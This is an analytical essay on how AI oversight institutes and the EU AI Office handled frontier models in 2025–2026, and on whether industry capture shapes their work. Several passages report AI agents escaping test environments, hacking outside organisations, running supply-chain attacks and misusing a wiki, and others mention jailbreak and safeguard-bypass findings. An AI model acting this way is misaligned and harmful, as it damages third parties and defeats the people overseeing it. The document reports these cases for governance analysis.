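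UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) names the models responsible. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

The institute published these figures on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported them the same day. The institute also accepted part of the blame. Its staff had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and misconfigured some tasks so that the agent wrongly believed there was no legitimate solution. They also had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. But the institute pointed out that the agent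 had sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, a detail the institute could have omitted if it had wanted to protect Anthropic.

On 28 September the institute published a post headlined "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. None of the institute's earlier headlines had named both a model and its fault. In the simulations, Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which Astra had fewer serious incidents than the related model Sol, with 34 across 54,218 tasks against Sol's 73. The institute had thus publicized a way in which Astra had got worse, though the model had otherwise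 improved.

In October the institute published one post on the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed, and another on why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack. By then it was publishing unfavourable findings about named companies fairly regularly, although it still didn't accuse any of them of negligence.

### The US institute's reports on Chinese models

The US institute's first evaluation of a Chinese developer was its harshest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests,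 compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in the release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The later reports have no such commentary. In December 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it scored 56.2% on a software engineering benchmark, against 63.0% for GPT-5, and 93.1% on a mathematics test, against 91.8% for GPT-5. Its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. People downloaded it a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 in its own.

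CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, whereas the gap was only two months by DeepSeek's own figures. The institute also found, in DeepSeek's favor, that the model was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It had chosen the benchmarks before it saw the results, so it is harder to accuse the institute of picking ones where DeepSeek did badly.

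CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more mixed. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) when it was released in June. No publicly available attack hijacked it, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when testers asked it to build working attacks step by step without stating a bad purpose, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did.

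The British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On another test, the best American models gained full control of the target software in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

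The US institute was harsher on Chinese developers in its choice of subjects. All five of its reports in the table since the 2025 renaming are about Chinese models, and American models appear only for comparison. In the DeepSeek report, OpenAI and Anthropic models complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests, which is unfavourable on its own but looks good next to DeepSeek's 94%.

The measurements are harder to fault. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US institute found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The two institutes are partners and share methods, so the UK result isn't a fully independent check, but the UK institute had no instruction to show that American AI was ahead.

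The American institute, by contrast, was following security policy when it chose Chinese frontier models, because President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs it to publish evaluations of them. In a letter published by his office (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd praised the institute for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Earlier that month, the White House had reportedly ordered the institute to stop publishing, but its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July.

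Differences in access are another possible explanation. The institute could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without asking Z.ai, but it saw unreleased American models under voluntary agreements that a critical report might put at risk. However, OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, which the institute tested for its DeepSeek and Kimi reports. The institute didn't need OpenAI's permission to make gpt-oss the subject of a report, so access can't explain why it didn't, though the Action Plan can.

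### Responses to five failures

Counting reports is a limited measure because the institutes chose what to test. Comparing responses to the same known failure avoids this problem. In the table, "None known" means there is no public record of a response, though there may have been a private one.

| Failure | UK institute | US institute and Commerce Department | European Commission | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
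| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety document, March 2025 | No post on its list | None known | AI Act duties not yet in force | Letter from British parliamentarians, August 2025 |
| Grok produces sexualized images of real people, January 2026 | No post on its list | None known | Investigation under the Digital Services Act, 26 January | Investigations by Ofcom, 12 January, and California, 14 January |
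| Reported way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Had tested the safeguards before release | Order to bar foreign users, three days after release | None known | – |
| OpenAI and Anthropic agents break into outside organisations, summer 2026 | Disclosed a similar incident in its own tests, 4 August | None known | Formal requests for information, as reported on 14 October | – |
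| OpenAI's agents misuse an Austrian wiki, confirmed on 5 September 2026 | None known | None known | Public rebuke, 11 September | Researchers expose an earlier attack by OpenAI's agents, 11 September |

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its first model card, a short document on the model's tests and limits, until 16 April. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers had promised to be open about such matters. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise in an open letter in August 2025. The UK institute was well placed to comment because its government had co-hosted the summit, but its list of posts contains nothing on the subject. An official may have raised it with Google directly.

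Authorities responded much faster to Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users of the social network X got it to undress women and children in photographs. Within four weeks of the new year, California's attorney general, the European Commission and Ofcom, which regulates online services in Britain, had all opened formal investigations. All three had legal powers over the matter and did not depend on xAI's goodwill. The UK institute was familiar with the subject, having published its approach to AI-generated child sexual abuse material on 17 December, but a statement from a research body would have added little when Ofcom was already investigating.

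The US Commerce Department took the most drastic step against an American developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to keep both models from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that officials had found ways to get round the safeguards.

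*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that American and British government testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards before release, and that no tester had found a general way around them. The government's letter gave no details to check Anthropic's account against.

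The order is poor evidence of rigorous oversight because the government published no finding that the company or anyone else could examine. It does show that an American department could act severely against a leading developer at very short notice. The ban did not last in its original form, since the UK institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

The two remaining failures involved agents that got out of control. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been using a wiki in Graz as a noticeboard. OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. Outside researchers made that attack public on 11 September, before any oversight body did.

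The evaluations the US institute published in July covered Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The UK institute disclosed its own incident but left the companies to disclose theirs. Only the European Commission publicly rebuked a developer, in remarks by its spokesman Regnier on 11 September.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office's first requests for information, dated 24 August, went to more than 30 providers, Cornelißen reported. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than that suggests, and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer further questions. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, little more than one for each company that received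 a request.

The companies with the closest ties to the Office seem to have received no formal requests in this first round. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) cites Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that the requests did not cover every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reported that the letters went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. A company could therefore avoid a formal request, at least for a while, by talking to officials. This might be a sensible use of the Office's small staff, but it also favours large developers, which can afford representatives in Brussels.

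Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary of the report in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she confirmed that the Office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

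News of the formal requests came less than three months after the hacking of Hugging Face in July, and the Office had no enforcement powers for the first days of that period. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel, most of whose members are academics, held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, according to the European Commission.

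The Commission was less forthcoming about OpenAI's misuse of the Austrian wiki. It confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Regnier warned that such reports were "not just a tick-box" but would not say when this one had arrived. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the affair for weeks before they confirmed it. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty or whether the Commission overlooked a breach.

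The Office may also lack authority over the conduct it is investigating. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the lawyers in Constantin's report argue that this exemption covers the escapes because they happened during tests. The same article of the Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test when the agent reached someone else's computers. The lawyers could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials and that nobody planned this. If the lawyers are right, the Office will have the power to recall models from the market but little control over how developers test them beforehand.

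Neither Constantin in October nor Mätzler in December reports a fine, a compelled evaluation or a recall, but we can infer little from this after only four months. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are more informative because the Office had a cooperative relationship with both companies and still decided that what they had volunteered was not enough.

### Whether private work wins more fixes

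The institutes' defenders can answer the charge of silence by pointing to faults that companies repaired. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, faster than a regulator could have forced it to. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The institute also says its access lets it support developers' safety decisions. Some silence is justified, because publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it gives criminals the method.

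That argument justifies delaying publication, but not permanent silence. Security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it, and the institutes did roughly this with their 2025 work on safeguards. Outsiders can't tell how much of the research the UK institute keeps private concerns flaws that companies have left unfixed. The known examples come from the institute and the companies, which have little reason to publicise unfixed flaws.

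The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt the further argument that a critical institute would lose its access. The UK institute named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its report of 4 August. By 28 September it had tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and published a harsher headline about it, so OpenAI evidently had not cut it off. But two months is a short time, and both developers had by then disclosed similar incidents themselves. The reports may therefore have done them little harm, and a company that had admitted nothing might react differently.

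Working privately with developers also suits some problems better than others. A developer wants to know about a hole in its safeguards, because criminals could use it and customers would object, so its interests largely match the institute's. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes unusually deep access for this kind of work. A developer has less reason to be open about how its own agents came to break into another company, since the answer could expose it to lawsuits and fines. The AI Office found the two companies' voluntary answers on that subject inadequate and sent formal requests, which neither institute has the power to do.

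## What changed when the US institute's leaders changed

The US institute changed leaders repeatedly from 2024 to 2026 while staying inside NIST and relying on voluntary access. Comparing its work under different leaders is therefore a fairer test of whether leaders' careers matter than comparing three bodies with different powers. But the president, his policy and the AI models also changed over the same period.

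### Kelly's year and the new mandate

Elizabeth Kelly, who came from the Biden White House, ran the institute from February 2024 to February 2025. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was head of AI safety. The institute signed its access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, and published two reports on American models jointly with the UK institute. NIST also lists draft guidance from that period to help developers assess and reduce risks. The institute was therefore most open about American developers when its director had never worked for one but its head of AI safety had.

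The Trump administration targeted the institute's staff before it changed the institute's mandate. *How AI safety is dying in government* (Axios, February 2025) reported that the institute was a target in the mass firing of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably on probation. They had also not been invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

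When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, Craig Burkhardt was acting director of NIST, according to slides by NIST (2025). Press accounts of the institute's leadership tend to skip the 14 months between Kelly's departure and April 2026, so it is hard to say who set its priorities then. The institute published two reports on named models in that period, both on Chinese models. The president's AI Action Plan had called for such reports, which explains the change of subject regardless of who was director.

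### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns to lead the institute. MeriTalk reported, citing his LinkedIn page, that he had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He would have been the first known director to come from a frontier developer, but his time in the role ended after four days.

The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, and that officials asked him to resign, according to MeriTalk's summary. Mitchell, however, reported that a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". By the department's account, Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when it selected Chris Fall.

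The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started and who made the decision, but not on the motive, because the department gave none. The circumstances support the Post's account. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. ABC News also describes a director hired and then fired within days. It is odd that the White House needed to "realise" something on Burns's LinkedIn page, but careless vetting could explain that.

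There were reasonable grounds to oppose Burns's appointment, since he would have come straight from a company whose models the institute tests and may have held its shares. But the department did not cite a conflict of interest, and the same administration had given David Sacks waivers to keep hundreds of AI-linked investments. If the Post is right, the White House objected to Burns's employer rather than to people from the industry in general.

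### Fall's three months

Fall had spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit. Before that he had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. In his first days in charge, the institute appeared to expand its work. On 1 May it published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out in April, and on 5 May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

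A few days later the announcement disappeared from the institute's website. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* cites sources who said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order the president planned to sign. The White House made this request even though Sriram Krishnan, the president's AI policy adviser, had helped broker the deals. The reports mention only the deletion, and nothing suggests that the companies withdrew.

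Fall had little say in the Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute seems to have tested the model days earlier. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. The institute's evaluations apparently had little influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic after the order, and the department lifted the last controls on 30 June.

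Anthropic said at the time that the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell later reported. The institute published no report that would let outsiders check this claim. A ban on publication can therefore help a developer, which can still quote the flattering part of a private test.

Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in its April statement the department had called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* notes that the department gave no other reason. Arvind Raman, who had taken over NIST three weeks earlier, also became the institute's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done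 so by 8 November.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on model tests while the government implemented the president's new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. Cairncross ran a White House office, so the instruction came from outside both the institute and the Commerce Department. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

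According to Gold, after the deletion in May the White House told the institute to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. Missing those meetings would have made it hard for the institute to argue for its right to publish.

The Journal's sources linked the order to fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The concern is reasonable, because attackers could learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what. The executive order also created a bureaucratic reason, because it let the NSA director decide when to share the results of the agency's classified test with developers and researchers. Public reports from another agency could have undercut that arrangement.

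The institute's next publications are hard to reconcile with the security explanation. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. It published a joint report with the UK institute on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 23 July, days before the date by which the developer planned to let anyone download the model. Both reports disclosed that the safeguards of the model tested allowed help with developing cyberattacks. If officials feared that test reports would guide attackers, they had good reason to withhold these two.

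Officials may have worried mainly about American models, which are more capable and whose abilities the government has more reason to keep secret. But the UK institute kept publishing its tests of those models and naming the models in the headlines.

The order's effect is also easy to misjudge. The institute published more reports on named models in July than in any other month, and the visible gap began only after 23 July. It had already gone almost five months without such a report between December 2025 and May 2026, so the later gap would prove little without the reported order. The institute had also published no known report mainly about an American model since its renaming, so the order may have blocked future criticism of American developers but did not end a recent practice of criticizing them publicly.

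The reports on Chinese models may have become narrower as well. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking had included such findings, but the summary of its GLM-5.2 assessment covers only capabilities, safeguards and security. Fear of cyberattacks doesn't explain the omission, and the president had told the institute in his Action Plan to study the subject.

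### Objections from Congress and OpenAI

The first known objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from the president's own party. On 26 June he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". His letter, which his office published, welcomed the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help researchers and American companies. His office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), first described him as leading "a coalition of bipartisan Senators". The letter has only his signature, and the office later edited the release.

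Democrats took up the matter in August. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and three colleagues wrote to six senior officials on 3 August about access to AI models, asking how the government decides to restrict a model and what part the institute plays (U.S. Senate, 2026). They objected mainly to the secrecy around the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI and did not mention the halted reports. But Khanna, in his own letter, asked Lutnick to justify the ban on reports, the deleted announcement and the departures of Burns and Fall. He wrote that the White House had ousted both men, although news reports described Fall's exit as a resignation.

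OpenAI's call for a stronger institute came in the week before the Journal's story and was not a protest against the halt. It still counts somewhat against the idea that developers had the institute silenced, as does Gold's report that much of the industry sees the institute as the government's natural contact for testing. But a company can want a well-funded technical partner in government without wanting that partner to publish the company's faults. Developers may also prefer to deal with an institute that depends on their consent rather than with the NSA or a regulator with legal powers.

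### Control from the White House

In October the White House moved to take more direct control of the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that three of its senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed, so the White House may have helped run the institute throughout Fall's tenure. If so, Fall controlled less than the title of director implies.

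Two former officials described a looser arrangement to ABC News in November, with staff reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the institute might tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, is the only person in this chain of command with a documented industry background. That gives the loyalty account some support, but the published reports of the June order name Cairncross, not Kratsios. In late November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would run the cyber director's office until the Senate decided on a permanent head. This put Clayton, who already led the president's AI task force, in charge of the office behind the halt. If the institute's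 reports resume under him with the same staff, it will be even clearer that the decision to publish is made above them.

Transformer describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would establish the institute in law and raise its funding to $20 million. A president would then find it harder to abolish the institute, but its reports would be safer only if the law also required the institute to publish them.

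### The periods compared

The publications column covers reports on named models. The Burns row treats him as having taken office, which the Commerce Department disputes.

| Period | Leader's background | Publications | Access agreements | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, February 2024 to February 2025 | White House economic policy | Two, both on American models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Christiano joined as head of AI safety |
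| February 2025 to April 2026 | Leader unclear | Two, both on Chinese models | Earlier agreements continued | Administration targeted recent hires for dismissal |
| Burns, four days in April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | None | None | No known change |
| Fall, April to July 2026 | Energy Department, MITRE | Two, both on Chinese models | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; notice deleted | Testing continued |
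| Raman, since July 2026 | Purdue University, NIST | One, on a Chinese model, within days of taking over | None known | About 30 people in August; three senior officials to report to the White House |

Access widened under Fall while publicity shrank, so access agreements are a poor measure of rigour on their own.

The quality of the testing is harder to track. Transformer reports that the institute is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. Yet the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that the US institute found. A year earlier, the US institute had found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent. It may have found less in 2026 because it is small, or the order to avoid publicity may have kept its findings out of the companies' documents.

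Christiano provides some continuity, since he worked at the institute under both presidents. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a significant stake in it, while remaining a senior technical adviser at the institute. He agreed to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This is an unusually direct form of the revolving door, because he holds both posts at once. But the appointment came about three months after the order to stop publishing, so it can't explain the halt. The clearest harm to the institute is that an experienced evaluator can no longer help with its main work.

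The halt is hard to explain if leniency comes from officials with industry backgrounds. It began under Fall and continued under Raman, and neither has a known tie to an AI developer. Having a director from government and research did not keep the institute's reports public. Fall resigned six weeks after the news broke, which he might have done whether he opposed the order or agreed with it.

It fits just as poorly with the view that expertise from industry makes oversight stricter. The institute still had Christiano and kept testing models, but its expertise gave it no way to publish over the White House's objection and could at most have improved reports that the public never saw.

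The case therefore refutes only the strong claim that an oversight body falls silent because people from industry run it. It leaves open whether such people would make a difference where they had real discretion, for example in choosing which models to test or how bluntly to describe a fault to the company. It also doesn't rule out industry influence on the White House, where the president was listening to business leaders during the dispute over Anthropic's models.

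Burns's four days in the job are not evidence for either side of that question. He published no report and signed no agreement, and there is no record of any decision he made about a developer. He could not have seen an evaluation through from start to finish, since even the institute's quick report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the model's release, and the one on GLM-5.2 took a month. He might have been lenient with Anthropic out of loyalty, or strict because he knew where to look for problems. His removal is evidence about the White House's attitude to Anthropic. The government could learn how a director from a frontier developer would run the institute only by appointing one and keeping that person in the job long enough to test a former employer's model.

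## What interviews and coded documents show about industry influence

The history of the US institute covers only a few leaders and decisions, and officials made most of those decisions in private. Researchers have also studied industry influence on AI policy by interviewing experts, coding news articles and analysing the comments that companies and others send to regulators. This research covers more cases than any one institute's record, but most of the influence it describes does not depend on officials' past employers.

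### Interviews with policy experts in early 2024

Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry influenced it and the public lost out. In January and February 2024, they interviewed 17 people: one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of whom were in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, and no interviewee was listed as working at an oversight body.

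The interviewees looked at a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and picked out those that mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Framing the problem and the options | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who advise government | 10 |
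| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Revolving door | Moves between government and industry | 6 at most |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Flooding officials with material | 1 |

The figure for the revolving door is an upper limit. Wei and colleagues list only the most common answers, stopping at those given in seven interviews, and the revolving door is not on the list.

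The channels of influence that interviewees named most often are ones companies can use without having a former employee in government. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. They also worried that the voluntary commitments of July 2023 had set the agenda for later regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's draft of the September 2026 accord is a later example of agenda-setting. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry organisations hired 85% of them.

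Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Two said it was not yet a major issue, while others expected it to grow once rules took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that most credible leaders on AI policy either had ties to industry or would look for a job there after government. Another said that conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, partly because ethics offices did not know what the various jobs at AI companies involved.

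Most of the interviewees' examples were of people leaving government. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Another mentioned a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who went to Microsoft. These cases resemble Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic more than the UK institute's recruitment of researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, so they are weak evidence of how people from industry behave in government.

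The interviews come closest to testing the loyalty account on group identity. Wei and colleagues heard no suggestion that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as the legal scholar James Kwak argued financial regulators had with finance. This is only slight evidence against the loyalty account, because interviewees had few such officials to observe. The UK institute was then a few months old, and Paul Christiano had not yet joined its American counterpart. Outsiders might also find it hard to tell whether an official sympathises with industry or has been persuaded by its arguments.

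In seven interviews, interviewees worried that executives' status might sway elected officials, who might adopt executives' views out of respect for their technical knowledge or a wish to be close to a "cool tech CEO". Officials from any background could be swayed this way. A former OpenAI researcher might even be harder to impress than a career civil servant, having worked inside such a company.

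The former congressional staffer said that, in their experience, congressional offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. The staffer was talking about technical staff in industry-funded posts, so the effect may come from the funding rather than the knowledge. If knowledge is the cause, hiring experts could produce more moderate rules, which might be better designed but still look lenient on a simple scale of stringency. The staffer also recalled a hearing where former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company.

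Interviewees said that companies fund university laboratories and supply the computing power that research on large models needs, which makes it harder to use academics as a comparison group. One researcher recalled asking a small group of people at an AI ethics conference, all critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. The academics who chaired the drafting of the EU code may therefore have been closer to industry than their job titles suggest, though the interviews contain no evidence about them.

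Most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many worried about how much influence industry had. The majority feared capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, which is the danger in Stigler's classic theory. One of them thought the theory did not apply when training a model already cost a billion dollars, because that cost would keep newcomers out anyway.

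These views are a baseline from early 2024, when the EU AI Act was not yet law and the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any regulations on general-purpose AI. They predate the revocation of Biden's reporting duty, the campaign against state laws and the order that stopped the US institute from publishing. The researchers warned readers not to treat their findings as a prediction. They chose interviewees for their expertise and partly through personal referrals, so they did not claim that their sample was representative. The counts show how many interviews raised each channel, so 13 mentions for advocacy and four for donations do not mean that advocacy is three times as powerful.

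### Capture in 100 news articles

Birhane and colleagues looked for signs of capture in news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and two team members checked each of 100 articles for them. The team found 249 instances across two samples, which it had chosen in very different ways.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a private forum where researchers had shared news about AI regulation. The team drew them at random from a set of 100, but that set had been chosen to cover regulation and the narratives used to resist it, so the random draw does not make the 25 typical of the news.

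The other 75 articles were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. The periods covered the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. A Google News search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles because it considered them reliable. It then narrowed these to 181 about AI regulation and sampled from those.

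| | Researchers' forum | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving-door case | 24% (6 articles) | 5% (4 articles) |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The gap between the samples is largest for lobbying, which was about 15 times as common in the forum articles as in the Reuters ones. For the revolving door, the Reuters figure of 5% is the better guide to ordinary news coverage of AI regulation. But it measures only what journalists report, and they cover a minister who joins an AI company but usually not an engineer who moves from Google DeepMind to the UK institute.

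The ten revolving-door cases make up 4% of all the instances. Six were American, three British and one French. In four of them, two American and two British, officials also held a stake in a company while in office. Even a proven link between the ten cases and lenient policy would therefore not show whether past jobs or current shareholdings were responsible.

The definition of the revolving door covers moves in both directions between government and industry, so the ten cases cannot be counted as ten examples of industry staffing a government body. The University of Edinburgh's public summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, mentions only former policymakers who later advised or worked for AI companies. The French case may well be Cédric O, whom Birhane and colleagues mention in their introduction. If so, his career is part of the evidence in both the interviews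 and the news articles.

Two trained readers coded each article. Before comparing notes, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms in another 44, and none of the same in the remaining 35. Having nothing in common in about a third of the articles means they were applying the categories quite differently, even though exact agreement is hard to reach when there are 27 mechanisms to choose from and an article can contain several.

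The readers then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. Some disagreements were simple oversights, and others came from unclear definitions. For example, one reader labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, so the team limited that category to explicit threats. Discussion probably improved the results, but the same people had designed the categories, and another team might have reached a total well above or below 249. The ten revolving-door cases are probably more reliable than the total, since a change of job is easier to recognise than ethics washing.

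Some of the 27 mechanisms also stretch the meaning of capture. Two of the most common were disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm, but if it influences no official, Wei and colleagues would not call that capture. Another category covers governments that repeat the industry's position, but a government may hold that position for its own reasons.

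The number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three around the Paris summit in early 2025. Companies may have exerted more influence by then, or journalists may have paid more attention to it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changes in Reuters' reporting could affect their results.

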